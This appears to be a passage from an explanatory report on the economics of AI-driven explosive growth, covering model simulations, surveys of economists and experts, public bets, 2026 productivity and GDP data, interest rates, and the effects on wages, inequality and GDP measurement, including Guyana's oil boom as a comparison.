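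| Growth per year | About 30% by 2035 | About 18% | 15.4% in the year to 2030 |

The speed at which AI takes over work has the largest effect on growth. One way to test this is to change one assumption at a time in the Anthropic Institute's equations. If displaced workers found new jobs immediately, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by 43 percent. The gain falls to 14 percent if AI can affect only 20 percent of work, as in the modest scenario, and to 12 percent if people's use of AI is cut to 20 percent. But if AI raises productivity on each task by only 35 percent instead of 123 percent, GDP still rises by 31 percent, because firms add machines to do the automated work while the displaced workers produce something else. People do have to pay for the extra capital, however.

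Investment matters most in Epoch AI's model because it determines how soon AI can do each task. That timetable affects growth more than σ does. With σ at 0.3, the estimate that Jones and Tonetti's evidence favours for capital and labour, automating half of all tasks in Epoch AI's model would raise output at most 1.9-fold instead of 3.1-fold. If the automation took five years, the lower σ would cut growth from 26 to 14 percent a year. Leaving σ unchanged but taking 20 years would cut growth from 26 to 6 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerated greatly with much stronger bottlenecks. Research could matter more than the table suggests, because all three simulations restrict the feedback that makes growth explode in the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

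The simulations disagree much less when compared at similar levels of automation than their headline figures suggest. When AI can do 30 to 40 percent of tasks, Epoch AI's model gives growth of 12 percent in the cautious run and over 20 percent in the default one. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario gives 15 percent when people use AI for 30 percent of tasks. To reach that level of automation by 2030, machines would have to take over 8 or 9 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, about five times the past rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate. The simulations provide no independent evidence that this will happen, because Korinek and Suh and the Anthropic Institute choose the pace of automation, and Epoch AI's model derives it from an investment boom far larger than the real one.

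## Forecasts, bets and the evidence so far

Simulations cannot show how likely explosive growth is, so estimates of its probability rely on people's judgement. Researchers have surveyed economists and AI experts, and a few people have bet money on their forecasts. Economic data and interest rates provide a limited check on these opinions.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, taking eight hours on average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results with the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2026.

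Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited to take the survey, only about 3 percent finished it. Most of the economists in that group publish on AI, technology or growth, and only two were from the pool of Nobel laureates and other famous names. They probably know more about the subject than most economists do, but they also chose to spend a working day on the survey, so their views may not be typical.

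Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The growth rates for the slow and moderate scenarios come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median for yearly growth, 2045–49 |
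|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 3.5% |

Weighting the three growth rates by their probabilities gives 2.6 percent. The median economist's single forecast, taking everything into account, was 2.5 percent for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Most official and private forecasts for 2025–29 are around 2 percent.

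The other groups expected somewhat more from rapid progress, but nobody's median came close to 30 percent.

| | Median with rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Median with rapid AI progress, 2045–49 | Growth with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

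The last column gives the median of each group's high-end forecasts, so it doesn't show the highest individual forecasts. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' full ranges instead, the top tenth began at 10 percent growth, the highest rate their calculation allowed, though some experts' forecasts went well above that.

The economists thought extraordinary growth was very unlikely in the next few years. They gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. If it happened, the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would average more than 5.5 percent in 2025–29. The chance of both is therefore about 1.4 percent.

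The forecasts for the late 2040s are more surprising, because even in the rapid scenario the economists expected growth below the 4 percent or so of the post-war boom. By then, machines would have been better than people at most work for at least 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists reasons including slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some respondents noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Those with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. A few thought American GDP might stop being a useful measure, for instance because it might not count production in space.

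In February 2026, a separate expert panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the earlier main survey had, but its economic forecasts were about the same. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another of the institute's findings, that about four in five people in each group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030, though the question was not about GDP.

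### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham's 2025 review of forecasts concluded that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. These are the shares for growth in 2025–29:

| Source of the spread | Share |
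|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Of the part that comes from disagreement, different views about the economic effects of a given level of AI account for about 50 times as much as different views about how fast AI will improve.

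This result depends heavily on how small the economists expect those effects to be. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If one economist at each of these values expected rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5 to 3.3 percent, their overall forecasts would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. If both instead expected it to raise growth to 30 percent, their forecasts would differ by 3.7 points.

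So the finding is good evidence about economists who already expect modest effects, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth, because hardly any of those people took part.

Respondents may also have pictured different things, because the rapid scenario covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI far beyond it. Those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, which would leave people doing the physical work that limits growth in several economic models. Karger and colleagues also suggest that displaying past growth rates prominently beside the questions may have pulled the forecasts towards those rates.

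### Forecasts by people in and around the AI industry

Some prominent people in AI expect far more. Dario Amodei has forecast growth of 10 to 15 percent a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more, and Moll and Imas set out to rebut both forecasts. According to EconoTimes, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025, so this would take growth of about 7 percent a year, which is far short of explosive growth, and real growth would be lower still if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

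In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, its director Jaime Sevilla and its head of data Yafah Edelman discussed growth reaching 10 percent a year by 2035. They joked that economists would think them insane for going so high, and AI people for stopping there. They said the forecasting method breaks down beyond 2040.

Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's simulation, expects 30 percent growth to take longer than the simulation's default run suggests. He still disagrees with the surveyed economists about the effects of AI that could replace most workers. He and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth in that case at about even.

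At the cautious end, the labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is still above the median economist's forecast.

People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, but they benefit when investors expect a boom. Many of their forecasts are also hard to score because they describe what could happen without giving a probability, whereas the terms of a bet have to be exact.

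### The bet on 15 percent growth by 2033

In August 2026, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen bet against Moll and Ho that by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person will have risen by at least 15 percent within a year. There are three separate bets. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

Anyone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even by winning one time in five, so the odds imply a probability of 20 percent. If the five people care only about the expected payout, those betting on fast growth think the chance is higher than 20 percent and those betting against it think it is lower.

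*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* measures growth from the previous peak, so recoveries from recessions don't count. The parties will adjust the stakes for inflation and settle as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter. If the first figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the government's third estimate.

A probability of 20 percent is far above anything the surveyed economists suggest. One year of 15 percent growth and four years at 2.5 percent would bring the five-year average to 4.9 percent. The typical economist gave only a 10 percent chance that growth would average more than 4 percent over 2025–29. The bet runs four years longer than that forecast period, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

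If the fast-growth side wins the bet, Moll and Imas will have been wrong about the next 10 to 15 years. A loss for that side would be less informative. It would count against people who expect an explosion within a few years, but those who expect full automation in the 2040s could still be right about explosive growth.

### Bets on 30 percent world growth by 2043

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made two bets on growth of a full 30 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan, who took one of them, describes both in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins both bets if real gross world product in any year before 2043 exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier level. His other opponent, Ted Sanders, also pays if world energy consumption meets the same condition, so Barnett could win that bet even if output never grew that fast.

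Both bets are at four to one, with stakes in American shares bought in July 2023. Caplan put up $2,000 worth against Barnett's $500, and the stakes in the bet with Sanders are twice as large. Caplan chose shares because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in the world Barnett expects. This makes the implied probability harder to infer. If shares were worth five times as much after explosive growth as without it, Barnett would break even in dollars at a probability of about 5 percent instead of 20 percent. Each of those dollars would also matter less to him, because he would be living in a much richer world.

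Barnett relies on the argument from machine labour, which is that companies can copy software and build chips much faster than people can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asks how gross world product could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. Permit delays are a serious objection, but his bet concerns growth of 30 percent a year, which would take 2.6 years to double output. Doubling it in one year would require a growth rate more than three times as high.

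These bets are a better test of explosive growth than the one on the United States, because a boom in one small country would not be enough to win them. But if Barnett loses, the bets will not be settled until 2043.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA. Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. In 2025, the rate was 0.1 percent in the first quarter, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 3.4 percent, then raised in a routine revision. At the end of November, a running estimate for the fourth quarter was 2.9 percent, according to Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

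Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should be a better sign of AI's effects, because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the highest in six years. It grew 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
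|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has clearly risen since the 2010s, but only to its long-run average. In manufacturing, where large numbers of robots should raise productivity first, it fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon also have a bet on this figure. Brynjolfsson wagered that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s, and Gordon expected less. Brynjolfsson is well ahead. On the official figures, he would still win if productivity growth slowed to about 0.8 percent a year until the end of 2029. But according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, which describes the bet, the researcher Daniel Rock thinks that the gains so far probably come from the machine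 learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in the figures. The bet will show whether productivity growth was weak or decent this decade, but explosive growth might or might not follow in either case.

The labour share is another indicator, because full automation would push it towards zero. In the third quarter, workers received 52.7 percent of output outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This measure runs lower than the 60 percent usually quoted for national income. The record low is consistent with automation, but other forces, such as rising profit margins, can also lower the share. A fall of several percentage points within a few years, together with faster productivity growth, would be much stronger evidence.

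### Spending on data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies spend on data centres. BEA gives faster investment as one of the two main reasons growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes all investment, not just spending on AI.

A data centre adds less to GDP than it costs to build if some of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre in America and $70 million of that goes on equipment made abroad, the project adds only $30 million to American GDP.

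The spending will probably keep rising for a while. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud computing companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026. The macroeconomists surveyed expect growth to continue, but consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession. An investment boom shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but it would raise GDP whether or not they are right, so it doesn't show which side is right about AI's effect on growth.

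Moderately faster growth would not settle the question either. Several years of growth at 4 or 5 percent would count against the lowest estimates of AI's effects, but Moll and Imas use that range as their baseline, and an economy on its way to 30 percent would have to pass through it. Growth above 10 percent over four quarters, measured from the previous peak, would be hard to reconcile with the modest forecasts.

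### What interest rates could reveal

Bond markets might give an earlier signal, because prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term interest rates should rise sharply if investors foresee explosive growth. People who expect to be ten times richer in a decade have little reason to save and some reason to borrow against their future income. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

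The standard formula uses the same ρ (impatience) and η (how quickly extra consumption loses value) as Binder's calculation of saving:

real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth in consumption per person

The real rate is the rate after inflation. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. If η is 2, expected growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of 61 percent. No rich country's government pays real rates near 31 or 61 percent on long-term bonds, so investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth.

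Investors could still think growth of 30 percent a year has a fair chance. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of ten years of such growth and an 80 percent chance of ten years at 2 percent. In the same framework, the ten-year real rate rises by only about 2 percentage points, because bonds remain valuable in the slow-growth future, which is still likelier, and investors price them mostly with that future in mind. A 5 percent chance would add about half a point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. We can therefore use interest rates to rule out that investors are nearly certain of 30 percent growth, but we can barely tell from them whether investors put the odds at 20 percent, as in the August bet, or much lower, as the surveyed economists do.

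A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous, because people would have less reason to save whether they expected AI to bring rapid growth or human extinction, and less saving pushes rates up. Share prices are no clearer, because faster growth means higher future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

The evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes from ordinary times. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues found similar results with surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. But inflation-linked bonds, the best measure of real rates, have existed for only a few decades, so the 10- and 20-year periods overlap heavily, and none included growth anywhere near 30 percent. At best, market rates show what investors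 believe, and investors may be judging AI from the same history of slow growth as the economists in the survey.

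## What 30 percent growth would mean for living standards

American GDP per person was $90,012 in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Gross domestic product per capita*. The table shows what it would be in later years, in 2025 prices, if it grew 30 percent a year and if it grew 2 percent a year, which is close to the long-run trend.

| Years of growth | GDP per person at 2% | GDP per person at 30% |
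|---|---|---|
| 5 | $99,000 | $334,000 |
| 10 | $110,000 | $1.24 million |
| 25 | $148,000 | $63.5 million |

Real GDP per person grew 1.8 percent, or about $1,600, over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*. Growth of 30 percent a year would add $27,000 a person in the first year and $286,000 in the tenth year.

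Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares parents with the children they have at 30. If the economy grows by 7 percent a year, the children end up about eight times as rich as their parents. At 20 percent, Harford says about 500 times, but he rounds to three doublings a decade, and the exact figure is 237. At 30 percent, the children end up about 2,600 times as rich.

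These figures are GDP per person, not household income. They include the factories and data centres that an economy builds, and they are averages, so very few people might receive that much.

### Output that goes back into machines

To grow by 30 percent a year, an economy would probably have to invest far more than the 18 percent of GDP that the United States now puts into private investment. If we ignore trade and count government purchases as consumption, Americans consume the other 82 percent, or about $73,800 per person. If half of today's output went into investment instead, consumption would fall 39 percent, to $45,000 per person.

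If growth reached 30 percent immediately, consumption would pass its old level in less than two years and reach $620,000 a person after ten. If people reinvested three quarters of output, consumption would start at $22,500 a person and take four and a half years to recover. Few voters would accept either cut. People could instead keep consumption where it is and invest only the extra output, as in Binder's calculation of how the American economy might become automated, but then growth would start more slowly.

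Part of the investment would only replace worn-out machines, but GDP includes that spending just as it includes spending on additional machines. Suppose each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year and 20 percent of capital wears out annually. Investing half of output then gives growth of 30 percent, but a fifth of output only replaces worn-out capital.

### Workers and owners

At a labour share of 60 percent, today's GDP provides about $54,000 a person in labour income and $36,000 in income from capital. The next table shows how ten years of 30 percent growth would change those amounts, depending on how far the labour share falls. The figures are averages over the whole population, including children and retired people, and they include income that owners would reinvest.

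| Labour share after ten years | Labour income per person | Change from today | Capital income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $745,000 | 13.8 times | $496,000 |
| 10% | $124,000 | 2.3 times | $1.12 million |
| 5% | $62,000 | 15% higher | $1.18 million |
| 1% | $12,000 | 77% lower | $1.23 million |

In an economy almost 14 times as large as today's, workers as a group would earn the same total as they do now if labour's share of income were 4.4 percent, and less if it were lower.

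A small stake in the machines would make up for a lot of lost wages. In the 5 percent case, someone with a tenth of the average person's capital would receive $118,000 a year from it, more than twice what the average American now earns from work. A 10 percent tax on all capital income, shared equally, would also pay each person $118,000 a year. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a Bank of England lecture, Korinek (2026) warns of "unprecedented income concentration" and lists a universal basic income and universal ownership of capital among the possible responses.

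Governments would have to change what they tax. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy* that rich countries rely mainly on income and payroll taxes, so a government could lose much of its revenue during a boom. Korinek expects the problem to be worst for countries whose people own few of the machines. They would have little capital income to tax and would depend on foreign governments to share their tax revenue.

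### When wages rise and when they fall

The labour share can fall almost to zero while wages rise, as long as output grows faster than the share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots with immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough workplaces. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specialising. The original workers' total pay rises, though some of them may lose.

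In the simplest model, capital and labour are the only inputs, and all the improvement is in machines. The wage then depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between machines and people:

yearly change in wages = (yearly change in output)^(1/σ)

Both changes are written as multiples, so 30 percent growth is 1.30. If σ is 2, wages grow by 14 percent a year, and after ten years workers receive 16 percent of income. If σ is 10, wages grow by 2.7 percent a year. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages do not grow, and after ten years workers receive the break-even share of 4.4 percent of income.

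Wages can also fall because robots compete for investment with the equipment workers need. Suppose an investor can buy either a robot that works alone or a van for a human driver. When robots improve, investors buy them instead of vans until vans become scarce enough to earn the same return. Drivers then share fewer vans, so each delivers and earns less. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this effect, if equipment receives 40 percent of the income in the sector that employs people, workers' own productivity has to improve two thirds as fast as the robots' to keep wages from falling. If robots already in use became ten times as productive and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 78 percent.

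Limited land holds down wages, because more machines have to share the same space. If land receives 5 percent of income and only machines improve, wages still rise as long as σ is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages fall towards zero. Korinek and Suh's simulated 85 percent fall in wages comes from a different model, in which machines take over every task. Trammell and Korinek caution that this result depends on how that transition happens.

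Nobody knows which of these cases would apply, because it depends on the direction of future inventions. People might also keep paying for human work that machines could do, such as childcare, sport and religious services. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses never fell to zero after motor vehicles replaced them. Far fewer horses had work, however, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

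### Output for people and output for AI systems

A boom might leave households little better off without making anyone else much better off either. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, Korinek asked "growth in what?" GDP counts a new server farm as investment, but the electricity and maintenance that AI systems use are mostly inputs, like a baker's flour, so they do not add to GDP separately.

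Korinek imagines two islands that trade. People live on one and sell oil to the other, where AI systems produce services using technology that doubles every year. The services are astonishing, but people spend only a small part of their income on them, and energy gets more expensive as the AI island buys more of it. An economist on the human island would record modest growth, while output on the AI island almost doubled every year. Korinek saw an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy as one of the central scenarios, and thought expensive energy might even make people poorer.

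Suppose AI services stay at 5 percent of consumer spending while their quantity doubles every year and nothing else improves. People's real consumption then grows by about 3.5 percent a year. After ten years they have 1,024 times as many AI services, but their overall consumption is only 41 percent higher. People who own oil do better than this because its price has risen, and everyone else pays more for heating.

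Official GDP figures could show explosive growth even if most of the new output were server farms and robot factories, because GDP includes investment. Consumption per person would be a better guide than GDP to whether people were benefiting.

Korinek and McKelvey have tried to measure the AI island in the real American economy. For 2025, they count $110 billion of computing for training and research and $164 billion of AI services, then subtract $23 billion for electricity and labour from outside the island. The result is about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, roughly the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. The figure is rough, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their computing between training and serving customers, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split.

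### How prices change measured growth

Statisticians add up different goods by weighting them by price, and when some prices collapse, the choice of weights can matter more to measured growth than what the economy produced. For example, an economy might make only AI tutoring and human nursing, and initially spend the same amount on each. Over ten years, tutoring output rises 100-fold and nursing output stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two services is 0.5, the price of tutoring relative to nursing falls to one ten-thousandth of its initial level.

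| Prices used as weights | Output after ten years (before = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 50.5 | 48% |
| Prices at the end | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Prices brought up to date every year | 2.0 | 7% |

The economy produced the same things in every row, but its measured growth was explosive at the old prices and very small at the new ones. BEA uses a version of the third method, called a chained Fisher index. For each year, BEA calculates growth at that year's prices and at the previous year's, takes the geometric average of the two, and then multiplies the yearly results together.

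The third method is the most sensible for judging living standards, because it values extra tutoring at roughly what people would pay for it at the time. It also shows the Baumol effect, since measured growth falls from 23 percent in the first year to 0.6 percent in the tenth, even though tutoring grows by 58 percent every year. A chained index could therefore show 30 percent growth for a decade only if most of the things people spend money on kept improving quickly. Households would gain much more from that than from 30 percent growth in steel output or computing.

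Better quality is harder to measure, because statisticians have to decide how much ordinary tutoring one hour with an excellent tutor is worth. Korinek and McKelvey group AI models by their scores on standard tests and track the lowest price within each group. The price per word fell by about 97 percent a year. Since answers became 2.2 times as long each year, the cost per answer fell by 94 percent. Spending on running the models rose 2.4-fold, so by this measure users got about 39 times as much from AI each year as they had the year before.

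Almost none of the improvement in AI appears in GDP. At market prices, the AI island grew by 145 percent in 2025, or by more than 2,600 percent after adjusting for quality. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American real GDP growth would have been 4 percentage points higher that year if all the improvement had passed into final goods. They call this an upper bound, and it is surely far too high, since someone who asks a more powerful model for a pancake recipe, for example, gets much the same pancakes as before.

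Researchers looked for similar measurement errors when the internet spread, and concluded that they were real but too small to explain the slowdown in measured productivity. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI matter much for headline GDP today. They expect a larger problem if AI replaces workers, because the benefits of better computers would no longer be limited by how fast people could use them.

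### Free services and scarce places

If a family stops paying $50 an hour for a maths tutor and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $50 for every hour of lessons, even if the child learns just as much. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes free AI services because it is based on the computing that companies use, not on what customers pay. GDP can also overstate gains. When parents who looked after their own children start paying for a robot nanny, GDP rises even if the children get no more care.

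Some things stay scarce however much the economy produces. If a lake has room for 100 houses, only 100 families can live beside it, whether the average income is $90,000 or $1.24 million. Higher incomes only push up the price. Front-row seats and places at the most admired school also stay scarce, because part of their value comes from other people not having them.

The distribution of income matters more when some goods stay scarce. Suppose average income rises 13.8-fold over ten years but the labour share falls to 10 percent, so that workers earn only 2.3 times as much as now. If the price of land rises in line with average income, a worker's pay will buy only a sixth as much land as before. The worker might own many cheap machines but have to move far from the city to afford land for a house.

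### What each doubling adds

A second car is usually less useful than a first. The η in Binder's saving formula describes how quickly extra consumption becomes less useful as people consume more. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. The table gives the wellbeing gains from 30 percent growth as multiples of the gain from the first doubling.

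| η | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If η is 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the wellbeing that further growth could add. After ten years of 30 percent growth, another 15 would multiply consumption by 51 but improve people's lives only slightly. If η is 1, those 15 years would add more wellbeing than the first ten. The usual estimates of η range from 1 to 2, so they are consistent with very different views of how much Jones's 1,000-fold rise in income would matter.

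If η is high, it matters more who gets the money. With η at 2, doubling the consumption of someone living on $5,000 a year adds 18 times as much wellbeing as doubling that of someone living on $90,000. A modest boom that reached poor people could then do more good than a much larger one that didn't.

These calculations assume that people would consume more of the same kinds of things. Medical discoveries might be different, because people who are already comfortable will still pay a lot for more years of healthy life. A cure for dementia could improve lives more than doubling spending on clothes and cars many times over, but it might add little to GDP if the treatment were cheap.

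### Working less

People might also take part of the gain as free time. If hourly pay rose 13.8-fold in ten years, someone who now works 40 hours a week could earn today's income in under three hours. That person could also work 15 hours a week, as John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people eventually would, and still earn five times as much as now.

If everyone did this and output depended on their work, GDP would grow by about 18 percent a year instead of 30. Growth would fall short of the explosive threshold because people preferred an afternoon off to a bigger house. They would be better off for having the choice, but GDP would reflect only the lost output and not the value of the free time.

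Under full automation, people could stop working without reducing output much. Whether they enjoyed their free time would depend on whether they had another source of income, such as a pension. Korinek also worries about what would give people meaning and some control over their lives, and asks whether work should be mandatory.

### If everyone lived like today's rich

Doubling consumption matters most to people who have little, so much of the benefit from explosive growth could come from poor countries catching up. Davidson described an extreme version in which consumption grows 100-fold in 18 years and everyone consumes $1 million a year, as some rich people do now. He added that some people may consume $10 million a year, which would make the possible gain 1,000-fold.

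GDP would probably rise less than 100-fold even if the plan worked. People who spend $1 million a year pay for cooks, nannies, private tutors and houses in places where other people would like to live, rather than for 100 times as much food. If robots could cook and teach for everyone, the price of those services would collapse, and a chained index would give them little weight. Nobody could supply eight billion people with houses in the best parts of Manhattan. But a family that now lives on $2,000 a year would still gain a doctor and a private tutor, and it would matter little to them whether statisticians recorded the gain as 100-fold or 20-fold.

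Jones doubted that AI would fix the corruption and conflict that keep many countries poor. He raised a similar doubt about poverty in the United States, where the distribution of income changes slowly.

If poorer countries caught up with rich ones, world output could grow explosively for several years without any growth in rich countries. American GDP per person was $64,414 in 2020, according to FRED, or 6.4 times the world average of about $10,000 that Davidson used. With world output growing 30 percent a year, raising everyone else to the American level would take seven years. But the poorest countries, with about a hundredth of American income, would have to grow 93 percent a year to reach that level in the same time.

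The skilled labour that Davidson expects AI to supply could bring large gains in countries where the government works reasonably well but hospitals cannot find enough doctors. It would do less in countries that are at war, or where investors won't fund a factory, even one that AI can design, because officials might seize it.

### Guyana's oil boom

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, has already had several years of growth above 30 percent. It began producing oil in December 2019. According to the International Monetary Fund, real GDP grew by about 43 percent in 2020, 20 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2022, 34 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2024. Output rose more than fivefold in five years, an average of 40 percent a year.

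The World Bank estimates that nearly half of Guyanese people lived on less than $5.50 a day just before the boom. If every household's income had risen as fast as output, anyone who had more than about $1 a day in 2019 would have passed $5.50 by 2024. Household incomes could not rise that fast because most of the oil money did not go directly to households. Guyana's contract with a group of companies led by ExxonMobil lets the companies keep up to 75 percent of the revenue to recover their costs. They share the rest equally with the government, which also gets a 2 percent royalty. When the companies claim the full 75 percent, the government receives $14.50 from every $100 of oil. Families benefit when the government spends that money, or when they find work with the oil companies and their suppliers.

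An AI boom could create a similar gap between output and household income if foreigners owned most of the machines. Guyana is otherwise a poor guide to an AI boom. Like Equatorial Guinea, it sold its oil abroad, and its output rose in steps as new production vessels started pumping. The economy outside oil grew much more slowly, though still by more than 10 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Oil also did not replace Guyana's teachers, farmers and drivers, who could ask for higher pay as money came into the country. Under full automation, employers could use machines for those jobs too.
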